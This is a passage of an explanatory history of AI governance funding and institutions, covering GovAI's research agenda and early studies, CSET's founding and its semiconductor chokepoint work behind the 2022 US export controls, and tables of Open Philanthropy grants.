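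Dafoe addressed his research agenda to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritise extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists. But he defined transformative AI more broadly than Open Philanthropy did, as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. His definition includes changes smaller than the industrial revolution but larger than the reorganisation of a single industry. He wanted the field to learn from the many people who study AI's more ordinary effects, and he accepted that this might draw attention away from the largest ones.

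To motivate the work, Dafoe imagined that within a year a leading laboratory realises it could probably build AI with superhuman abilities in strategic areas, with a big push lasting 6 to 24 months. These areas might include cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. In this scenario, nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to make them safe, and Dafoe asked what the laboratory and governments should do. For him, AI governance meant preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

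He named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, surveillance, social manipulation and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to leaders and help them keep it.
- **War between great powers.** AI could make a first strike more attractive, or speed up a crisis until people can no longer control it.
- **Misaligned superhuman AI.** Developers could build systems that do not fully share human values, with human extinction as one possible result. A race would make this more likely.
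- **Erosion of values through competition.** Even without a disaster, people and countries might repeatedly give up things they care about in order to keep pace with rivals.

Only the third requires an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, so solving alignment would leave the other three.

Dafoe sorted the questions into three clusters and compared them to planning a new city. The planners need to know the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape). They must deal with developers, residents and businesses that want different things (AI politics). And they need an idea of the best city they could build if everyone cooperated (ideal governance).

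#### The technical landscape

Dafoe put the speed and breadth of progress first in this cluster, because a sudden advance across all tasks would make it pointless to study the order in which abilities arrive. If progress is uneven, that order matters a great deal. For example, AI that can reliably verify a treaty might arrive before or after AI that can disarm an enemy in a single cyberattack. Dafoe also wanted researchers to ask whether new abilities favour attackers or defenders, and whether they give an advantage to whoever acts first.

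A second group of questions is about measurement. Dafoe wanted researchers to track the main inputs to AI (computing power, talent, data, ideas and money) and to model how they turn into performance, with predictions that others can check. In his account, a good warning sign almost always appears when the important event is near and almost never otherwise. It should also be hard to game, so that a laboratory can't produce it with a trick unrelated to the event.

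The FHI race model of 2013 assumed that safety precautions slow a team down. Dafoe asked by how much, and set out the range of opinion. Safety adds perhaps 1–10% to the cost of developing a system if it is easy, 10–100% if it is moderately hard, and more than 100% if it is very hard. In the middle of this range, much depends on whether companies have the right incentives and whether accidents that people can recover from come before one that they can't. Fairly ordinary institutions might cope if safety is cheap and a small lead over rivals is worth little, but the world may need far more radical ones if safety is expensive and small leads are valuable.

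#### AI politics

The largest cluster deals with how governments, companies and publics will pursue their interests, beginning with domestic politics. Dictators have historically needed soldiers who are willing to fire on crowds, and autonomous weapons might remove that need. But AI could also strengthen citizens. In Dafoe's example, software could help voters promise to support a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate promises the same.

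Dafoe thought public opinion could force a government to act. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not very important. But the United States still reoriented its technology policy within months. Dafoe wanted to know what might cause a similar reaction to AI.

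On the world economy, he asked whether a few companies would capture most of the profits and whether countries would respond by protecting national champions. Companies might also move to where taxes were lowest, leaving governments unable to pay for retraining or redistribution. These questions would matter most before AI became a serious military asset, because security concerns would probably override economic ones after that.

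The questions about international security include when a state might take control of AI research, what would start a race, and how countries could avoid or end one. Dafoe suggested that agreements are more likely when:

1. both sides see large gains from cooperating;
2. they already trust each other;
3. they agree on what compliance means;
4. each can easily check on the other;
5. neither would suffer much if the other cheated;
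6. neither has much to gain from cheating.

He thought AI looked worse than other technologies on the last four. It might do better on the first if countries came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to their existence. It might also do better on the second, because in 2018 he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races.

An international body could support an agreement in four ways, from least to most ambitious. It could set safety standards. It could also inspect countries and authorise sanctions against those that break the rules. It could enforce the rules itself. Or it could develop the technology under its own monopoly, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe later studied that proposal. According to GovAI's report for 2021, they found that radical plans for international control can win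 broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support may be weak and cynical.

#### Ideal governance

This cluster is about what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe asked which values different cultures and groups share, and which institutions could serve those values without a small group capturing them or a majority using them to oppress everyone else. He saw a tension between security and autonomy, because security might require close surveillance of AI projects or central control over them, and both threaten autonomy. He also wanted a simple, appealing picture of the benefits of cooperation, to give rivals a reason to stop competing.

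Dafoe called this the least developed part of the agenda. He recommended recruiting political scientists and constitutional scholars, who had long worked on such problems, so that the field would not try to reinvent good government.

The draft that Flynn quoted in 2017 had a fourth cluster, on designing policies. It was gone by 2018, perhaps because Dafoe shared some of Flynn's doubts about recommending policies early. Dafoe also declined to rank the questions and advised people to choose those that suited their skills and interests. Almost any social scientist could find something on the list to work on, whatever they believed about takeoff. This helped with recruitment, but the list gave funders little help in deciding what to pay for first.

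### Early studies

According to its January 2019 *About us* statement, GovAI published both foundational work, such as the agenda, and research on more immediate policy issues. Its early studies drew a lot of press coverage for such a small group.

#### The survey of AI researchers

The oldest of these studies predates GovAI. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, Dafoe and three colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences, and released the results in 2017. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within ten years, and about 25% within twenty. Most thought the consequences would very likely be good, but most also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

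Dafoe warned that these forecasts were not especially reliable, because nobody knew whether the respondents were good at assigning probabilities, and people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting it. Even so, the summary of a grant he won from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, cites the survey's one-in-twenty chance of disaster as a reason to fund the research.

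The first of those two decades ended in 2026 without AI that is better than people at every task, but one outcome is a weak test of a 10% forecast. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people, and their survey, which GovAI lists among its 2021 publications, has replaced the earlier one as a source for researchers' opinions on ethics and governance. To predict dates, forecasters now rely more on explicit models of narrower milestones, such as the AI Futures Project's model of when AI will surpass the best human coders.

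#### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and colleagues, February 2018) reviewed how criminals, states and others might use AI to do harm, and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and limit such attacks. FHI and GovAI prepared most of it. By GovAI's count, more than 50 news outlets covered it.

The report was a foresight exercise without experiments, and it started from the premise that people had paid much less attention to AI's misuse than to its benefits. That is no longer true at GovAI, which now describes its central focus as security threats from general-purpose AI, including those from today's systems.

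In a related paper, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more. They built simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. GovAI reported in 2019 that, in both cases, extra investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal skill. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker finds 10, of which the defender has on average fixed 1, leaving 9 usable. If each finds 50%, the attacker finds 50 and can use 25. But if each finds 90%, the defender has fixed 81 of the attacker's 90, again leaving 9. AI that makes flaws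 easier to find could therefore make software less safe at first and safer later.

#### The survey of the American public

In January 2019 Baobao Zhang and Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 Americans, conducted with the polling company YouGov. They chose breadth over depth because few people had studied the subject. They asked about automation at work, international cooperation, and which organisations respondents trusted to develop and regulate AI.

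An overwhelming majority thought that AI needed careful management. Zhang later wrote for the Brookings Institution that the public disagreed on how to regulate particular uses, such as police use of facial recognition, social media companies' algorithms, or autonomous weapons. It is easy to agree that AI needs "careful management", so the disagreement is probably more informative. Polls from the 2026 midterm campaign have replaced this survey as a source on current American opinion.

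#### Verifiable claims

A company may promise that its AI is safe, fair and private, but outsiders have little means of checking. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) suggested steps that developers and others could take to make such claims easier to verify. Researchers at OpenAI led the work. Of its 59 authors, 3 were GovAI researchers and 6 were GovAI affiliates, according to GovAI's report for 2020.

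Several of the same people published a shorter sequel in *Science* in December 2021. By 2026 outside evaluation was taking place. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is the sort of evidence that the 2020 report proposed making available to outsiders.

### Staff and money

GovAI remained small throughout. Its annual reports give these figures:

| Year | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | Summer or visiting fellows |
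| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 5 | A network of unstated size | None yet |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 | 5, from over 250 applications |
| 2020 | 9 | 21 | 7, about 5% of applicants |

Dafoe had told Wiblin and Harris that "almost a dozen" people were working at the centre, but he was probably including affiliates, some of whom had their main jobs elsewhere. By 2020 Flynn, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner were at CSET, and Miles Brundage was at OpenAI.

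In its first year the fellowship accepted about 2% of applicants, so many people evidently wanted to enter the field by 2019. The shortage Flynn had described was probably due to too few applicants having the right skills, or too few senior researchers to supervise them, rather than a lack of interest.

The reports for 2018 to 2021 give no annual budgets, so the best guide to GovAI's finances is its grants:

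| Date | Funder and recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy, to Yale | $299,320 | Two research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's costs in Oxford |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy, to Oxford | £323,646 (about $430,000) | Dafoe's research at FHI on the global politics of advanced AI |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $276,000 | Research on China, on relations between governments and AI companies, on verifying agreements, and on the strategic properties of AI |
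| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy, to GovAI | $450,000 | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher |
| 2021 or early 2022 | Open Philanthropy, to GovAI | $2,537,600 over two years | Research and training for people entering the field |

The source for the third grant's purpose is the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), a page published long after the award. The money was probably part of a $2 million round that Elon Musk funded for ten projects on safe and beneficial AGI, according to the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

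The date of the last grant is an inference. Open Philanthropy paid it through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which began handling GovAI's finances when GovAI left Oxford in 2021. The EA Forum's total for July 2022 seems to include it, because the last two grants add up to $2,987,600, just under $3 million. That total leaves out the earlier gifts to Yale and Oxford, which bring Open Philanthropy's support for Dafoe's groups to about $3.7 million.

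The first four grants in the table add up to less than $1.5 million. GovAI also worked with Zhang on a separate $250,000 grant, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded £13.3 million to FHI as a whole, which housed the centre and ran scholarship programmes that could supply it with researchers. Even so, the agenda and all the early studies came before the largest grant to GovAI itself. A few people with modest funding had therefore worked out what the field would study before more money allowed the centre to grow.

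### Leaving Oxford

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior position. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both jobs and that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment. GovAI decided to become an independent non-profit, as it explained to effective altruists in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. It had considered a similar move before, because a non-profit would have less administration and more freedom to expand, and most of its members already worked outside Oxford.

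The new organisation raised $3.8 million in 2021. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and several smaller funders. Dafoe became president and Garfinkel acting director. GovAI planned to do more to train people and develop policy. It now runs programmes in London and Washington.

The shift towards policy had begun before the move. GovAI had previously done mostly foundational work and seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. Asked about the announcement, GovAI said that over the past year or two it had produced more research that might give policymakers concrete advice. It gave three reasons: the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some of its staff were interested in the work. The second reason is some evidence that outside demand shaped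 GovAI's research more than a year before ChatGPT.

The question was whether GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies impartially if a DeepMind employee helped to lead it, since such regulation could affect the share price of Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that it wanted a board with no majority from industry, government or academia. It published a formal conflict-of-interest policy when it relaunched. Such rules can keep someone out of a particular decision, but they do less to stop a conflict from influencing the choice of research topics, where it is much harder to see.

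## How was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology founded, and what did it do?

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET. This averaged $11 million a year, about three times the total the foundation gave Dafoe's groups in the five years to July 2022. The university announced the centre the next month, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced the foundation's support the same day in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

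The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. He co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 plan for AI research, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown*. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018 to study what AI would mean for defence. He had also spent years in global health, co-founded the non-profit New Harvest, and researched existential risk at FHI.

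Most of his first colleagues came from government, universities or business. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology. Others had directed cyber policy at the Pentagon or served as chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Open Philanthropy listed seven colleagues, and only Helen Toner's biography included work for the foundation or GovAI.

Matheny chose Georgetown partly for its School of Foreign Service and partly for its location. CSET's offices were to be next to the Capitol.

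### Why Open Philanthropy paid for it

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a grant page that CSET's staff reviewed before publication. It expected more frequent demands for government action if AI research kept progressing quickly. New regulations or large funding decisions could then greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. The foundation therefore funded advice rather than any particular policy.

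Open Philanthropy also thought officials were already getting some bad advice. *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, argues that people in national security concentrate too much on technological superiority. A country that is ahead of its rivals can still have accidents, or suffer what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any single part, as the First World War did. Open Philanthropy counted arms races among these effects, along with first strikes by countries that fear losing their weapons if they wait. It worried that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse, and had paid for outreach about Danzig's report.

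The foundation called the grant an excellent bet, but it listed several ways in which the bet could fail:

- Advanced AI was so poorly understood that it might be too early to give officials useful advice.
- CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring about premature regulation, which could do harm.
- The centre depended heavily on Matheny. If he left, the foundation would have to reconsider its support.
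- Like any new organisation, it would meet problems that nobody had anticipated.

The second of these is surprising in a governance grant, because Open Philanthropy was about to spend $55 million informing the government about AI and was worried that the government might do too much about it.

The third came true within about two years. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and Dewey Murdick, previously CSET's director of data science, succeeded him. The foundation responded by giving more, so it evidently trusted the organisation without its founder by then. In 2019, though, it had described the grant as the best chance it could expect for some time to fill this gap, because of Matheny and the team he had assembled. Without someone like him, CSET might well not have been founded that year, whatever the funder believed about AI.

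### The money up to 2021

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. In August, CSET announced that the foundation had agreed to increase its grant by $42 million, but the foundation's page for that month's grant lists $38,920,000 over three years. Neither document explains the $3.08 million difference. CSET may have counted a smaller award or a change to an earlier grant, but that is a guess. The total is above $100 million either way, since the three amounts on the foundation's pages add up to $101.92 million.

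Other published totals are easier to explain. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which adds $55 million and $42 million but leaves out the January grant. The EA Forum entry on CSET presents the $100 million as money for the five years after July 2022. CSET says the money covers 2019 to 2025, so the centre had already spent some of it by then.

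CSET's other supporters included the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown itself. Their contributions were probably small, because Open Philanthropy funded CSET almost entirely in those years, according to the Examiner. Murdick told The Hoya, a student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and the new one a validation (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*).

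### Answering officials' questions with data

Matheny explained the plan in an interview at the launch, Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. In government, he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should prepare to defend itself against. He usually had less data than he wanted, because time was short or he couldn't reach the right experts. He wanted CSET to give his former colleagues the analysis he had lacked.

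He also thought that since about 2015, officials' demand for analysis of AI policy had grown much faster than think tanks could supply it. CSET would therefore spend its first two years on AI before adding other technologies.

CSET's work had three parts. The first compared countries' scientific and industrial strength in AI, using figures on investment, publications, data and hardware. The second examined how skilled people and knowledge move between countries, and how to design trade and immigration policies around that. The third covered AI's effects on other strategic technologies, such as cyber weapons, and how rivals could avoid accidents and miscalculations. CSET hired people who could work with large sets of patents and workforce records, and people who could read foreign languages.

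Murdick thought the funding made this model unusual among think tanks, because researchers could choose the most important topics without promising a donor short-term results. According to CSET, by August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports, about four a month since it opened. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked as research assistants.

CSET also listed the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the NSCAI among the bodies that had cited its research. This is fairly weak evidence of influence, as officials can cite a report to support decisions they have already made. The NSCAI's citations are even weaker evidence, since Matheny was one of its commissioners. CSET probably had more influence through former staff who had moved to the National Security Council and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Preparing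 people for such jobs was one of the centre's original goals.

### Mapping the semiconductor supply chain

CSET's best-known research examined which countries can make advanced computer chips and what they need to buy from each other to do it. These chips matter for AI because the leading methods require enormous amounts of computation. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, January 2021) mapped these capabilities and dependencies in full.

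They started by dividing the industry into segments. A company designs a chip, a factory (a "fab") makes it on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and another plant cuts, tests and packages it. These stages need inputs such as wafers, machine tools, design software, and core IP (reusable pieces of design that companies license to each other). Making a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and can involve 70 or more border crossings.

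Khan and colleagues then estimated how much each segment adds to the industry's total value, and what share of each segment belongs to companies from each country. The table combines their figures for South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe into one column for America's allies.

| Segment | Share of total value | US companies | Allied companies | Chinese companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | under 1% |
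| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 44% | 2% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Fabrication tools | 14.9% | 44% | 54% | 1% |
| Assembly and testing tools | 2.4% | 23% | 62% | 9% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 45% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 59% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 54% | 14% |
| Whole chain | 100% | 39% | 53% | 6% |

The last row is a weighted average. For China, fabrication contributes 7% of 38.4%, or 2.7 percentage points. Design adds 1.5 points, assembly 1.3 and everything else about 0.5, for a total of 6%.

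However, a country's share of total value doesn't show where it is vulnerable. Design software accounts for only 1.5% of the value, but engineers can't lay out billions of transistors by hand. So Khan and colleagues also rated China's ability to make each of dozens of products, on a scale from high to minimal. They called a product a chokepoint if advanced chips require it, only the United States and its allies make it, and China has little or no ability to make it.

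The most important chokepoint was photolithography, the step that draws the circuit. A machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other tools then carve the pattern into the layer below. The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Slightly older chips need argon fluoride immersion machines, which come from the Netherlands and Japan. Design software, inspection tools and the light-sensitive coatings were also chokepoints.

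The method has some weaknesses. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and most of the data is from 2019. Each company counts toward the country where it has its headquarters, so an American company's operations in China count as American. But the main finding doesn't depend on fine distinctions, because Chinese companies had about 1% of the market for fabrication tools.

The idea came partly from GovAI. An earlier CSET brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had named photolithography as the primary chokepoint. It cited a forthcoming paper by Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding to explain why dependence on a few foreign suppliers makes a technology strategic.

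### What CSET recommended

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned the map into a plan. He wanted China to remain dependent on imported chips, because democracies could then refuse to supply the uses they considered dangerous. The order of the steps was important:

1. The United States and its allies should stop selling China the equipment, materials and software it needs to build advanced fabs. Officials should presume that they will deny a licence. When they judged applications case by case, they typically approved them, so the controls had little effect.
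2. If that proved politically impossible or didn't work, they should restrict the software and licensed designs that Chinese chip designers use.
3. Once China had to import its advanced chips, they should block sales for purposes such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance, while still allowing sales for civilian use.

Khan also had to decide how advanced a fab should be before the controls applied. The industry labels each manufacturing generation by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2021 the most advanced was 5 nm, and China could make a small number of chips at 14 nm.

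| Controls apply to fabs at or below | Cost of the best chips China could still add capacity to make, compared with 5 nm | Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 projection | Khan's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term, since China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
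| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than 2 times | $0 | Effective for a long time, but perhaps with too little impact |

A wider ban would hold China back further, but it would also cost foreign toolmakers more sales and cover older tools that China was closer to making for itself. Khan thought a threshold of 28 nm or 16 nm would be more sustainable than one of 45 nm.

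He insisted that the producing countries act together. The United States makes no EUV or immersion lithography machines, so it could not close the main chokepoint alone. He also cited analyses suggesting that the American chip industry would decline under broad unilateral controls, as China bought from other suppliers.

Carrick Flynn, formerly of FHI, helped to develop this argument. In April 2020 he and Khan published a paper with the Brookings Institution on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* cites that paper. Flynn had advised in 2017 that arms races should be avoided. Khan responded to the objection that the policy could lead to one by arguing that China might start an arms race itself if it could make state-of-the-art chips. A critic could reply that cutting off a rival's supply is already part of an arms race.

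### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rule the most expansive use of export controls in decades. The rule also limited what Americans could do to help Chinese chipmakers and covered many foreign-made goods, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. The bureau said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that it acted because China used such chips for military purposes.

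OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days later. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so ChatGPT had nothing to do with them.

Some critics think CSET had a great deal to do with the controls. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists had spent years quietly urging the White House to be more aggressive towards China. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued that the controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET.

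The best evidence of CSET's influence on chip export controls comes from The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written CSET reports in favour of tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three were working in the Biden administration, as was Matheny. They quickly began turning their ideas into a plan, and several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at CSIS, considered CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government.

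The link is real, but "directed" is too strong. The first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology, to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying Huawei. It had also pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales. By Khan's own account, the Dutch government decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, more than a year before CSET published its map. Officials already knew that lithography mattered, but the map gave them a much more complete list of what else to control.

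Other advisers were making the same recommendation. According to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, the NSCAI called in its 2021 report for a presumption of denial on tools for making chips at 16 nm and below. Chris McGuire, who led research at the NSCAI, joined the administration too. The NSCAI's recommendation wasn't wholly independent of CSET, since Matheny was on the commission, but the commission had a mandate from Congress and its own staff.

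The push for controls came from the top of the Biden administration. Officials had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and they had the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The Wire China reported that Biden wanted the controls to be narrow, but told his team to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition with China more generally. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100 chip, which was about to enter full production. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, made the work seem more urgent.

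The final rule also departed from CSET's published advice. Khan had wanted to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes, and CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise recommended only targeted controls on chips. The rule instead set a presumption of denial for exports of the most advanced AI chips. Khan had also wanted the allies to act together, but the administration went ahead before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed. A Commerce official said this would show the United States had "skin in the game". Khan's brief uses the same phrase to argue that America could win its allies' cooperation by restricting its own products, so it may have influenced even this departure from his advice. In January 2023, the two countries agreed to follow.

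Khan and his former colleagues may have changed their minds in government or lost some of the arguments. Either is hard to reconcile with CSET directing the policy from outside. It is more plausible that CSET trained people and worked out options for a government that already wanted to act, and that the controls would have been slower or cruder without it.

Documents released in 2026 also raised the question of whose interests these people served. Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets the government borrow university staff. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, an AI company that later supported the controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the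 president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

It is harder to say whether the controls served the purpose of the original grant. Open Philanthropy had hoped to make officials less preoccupied with superiority. Three weeks before the rule came out, Sullivan said that being a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". This was close to the attitude Danzig had warned about. Several former CSET staff were among those carrying out the policy.

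Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that the controls allowed, and the Commerce Department banned those chips in October 2023. In August 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in return for giving the US government 15% of the revenue.

### Takeoff in the case for CSET

In arguing publicly for CSET, no one mentioned how long a takeoff would last. At the launch, Georgetown University asked Matheny whether the press described AI accurately. He replied that people should worry most about how fragile current systems were, since an undergraduate could fool most of them. He said these systems would not lead to Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and were more likely to produce "digital Flubber".

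This remark was about the systems of 2019, and Matheny could have made it whatever speed of takeoff he expected in later decades. He had worked at FHI, so he must have known the arguments, but he had a good reason to leave them out, because the director of a new think tank could easily lose the trust of generals and senators by talking about superintelligence. His silence is therefore weak evidence of what he believed, but it does show that Georgetown could host CSET, and officials could use its work, without taking any position on takeoff.

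Open Philanthropy had less reason to be discreet, and it openly discussed accidents with advanced AI and long-term outcomes on its grant page. It came closest to discussing takeoff when it remarked that governments will face more demands if research continues to progress quickly, but that concerns the pace of research in the next few years, before any takeoff. It also wanted officials to have good advice "over the long run", which would suit a gradual takeoff, or a sudden one that was still decades away. It was much more specific about the gap in expertise and Matheny's suitability to fill it.

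Takeoff did enter the Washington debate later, but mostly in its fast form. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that after ChatGPT many in American policy circles came to believe that AGI would arrive suddenly and that the first country to reach it would dominate permanently. Officials who accepted this saw it as a reason to do more to keep advanced chips from China.

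## How much did Open Philanthropy spend on AI governance, and how did it choose?

From 2015 to 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded between $66 million and $98 million for AI governance. The range is wide because many of its grants also paid for other things, such as technical research, and the foundation usually didn't know how recipients divided the money. At either end of the range, most of the governance money went to two organisations, CSET and OpenAI.

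### The grants

In a footnote to his 2020 post, Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He guessed whether governance work accounted for under 35% of each grant, 35% to 90%, or over 90%. He picked the cutoffs for convenience, and his guesses had no official role in the foundation's budgeting.

The table below adds the amounts, most of which come from the foundation's own grant pages or from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Good Ventures is the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money funds Open Philanthropy's grants. The rest come from copies of grant pages, such as Longterm Wiki's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*.

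| Year | Recipient | Amount | Share for governance | Source of amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | 35–90% | Longterm Wiki |
| 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | 35–90% | Open Philanthropy |
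| 2016 | George Mason University, for Robin Hanson | Missing | Over 90% | |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 35–90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Yale University, for Dafoe | $299,320 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Center for a New American Security, for Danzig | $260,000 | Over 90% | Good Ventures |
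| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours | $510,000 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | FHI, for Dafoe | About $430,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | Center for a New American Security, for Danzig | $400,352 | Over 90% | Good Ventures |
| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | Over 90% | Longterm Wiki |
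| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | 35–90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours | $4,795,803 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 80,000 Hours | $3,457,284 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | FHI, research scholars | $1,586,224 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
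| 2020 | Oxford University, doctoral places | $939,263 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Scholarships for AI policy careers | $593,540 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $550,688 | Over 90% | Longterm Wiki |
| 2020 | WestExec, a consulting firm | $540,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Wilson Center, June | $496,540 | Over 90% | Good Ventures |
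| 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Over 90% | Longterm Wiki |
| 2020 | CSIS | $118,307 | Over 90% | Good Ventures |
| 2020 | Center for a New American Security, October | $116,744 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford | $67,000 | Over 90% | Good Ventures |
| 2020 | RAND, for Andrew Lohn | $30,751 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel, a consulting firm | $25,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
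| 2020 | Center for a New American Security, planning grant | $24,350 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Andrew Lohn | $15,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Wilson Center, February | Missing | Over 90% | |
| 2020 | World Economic Forum | Missing | Over 90% | |

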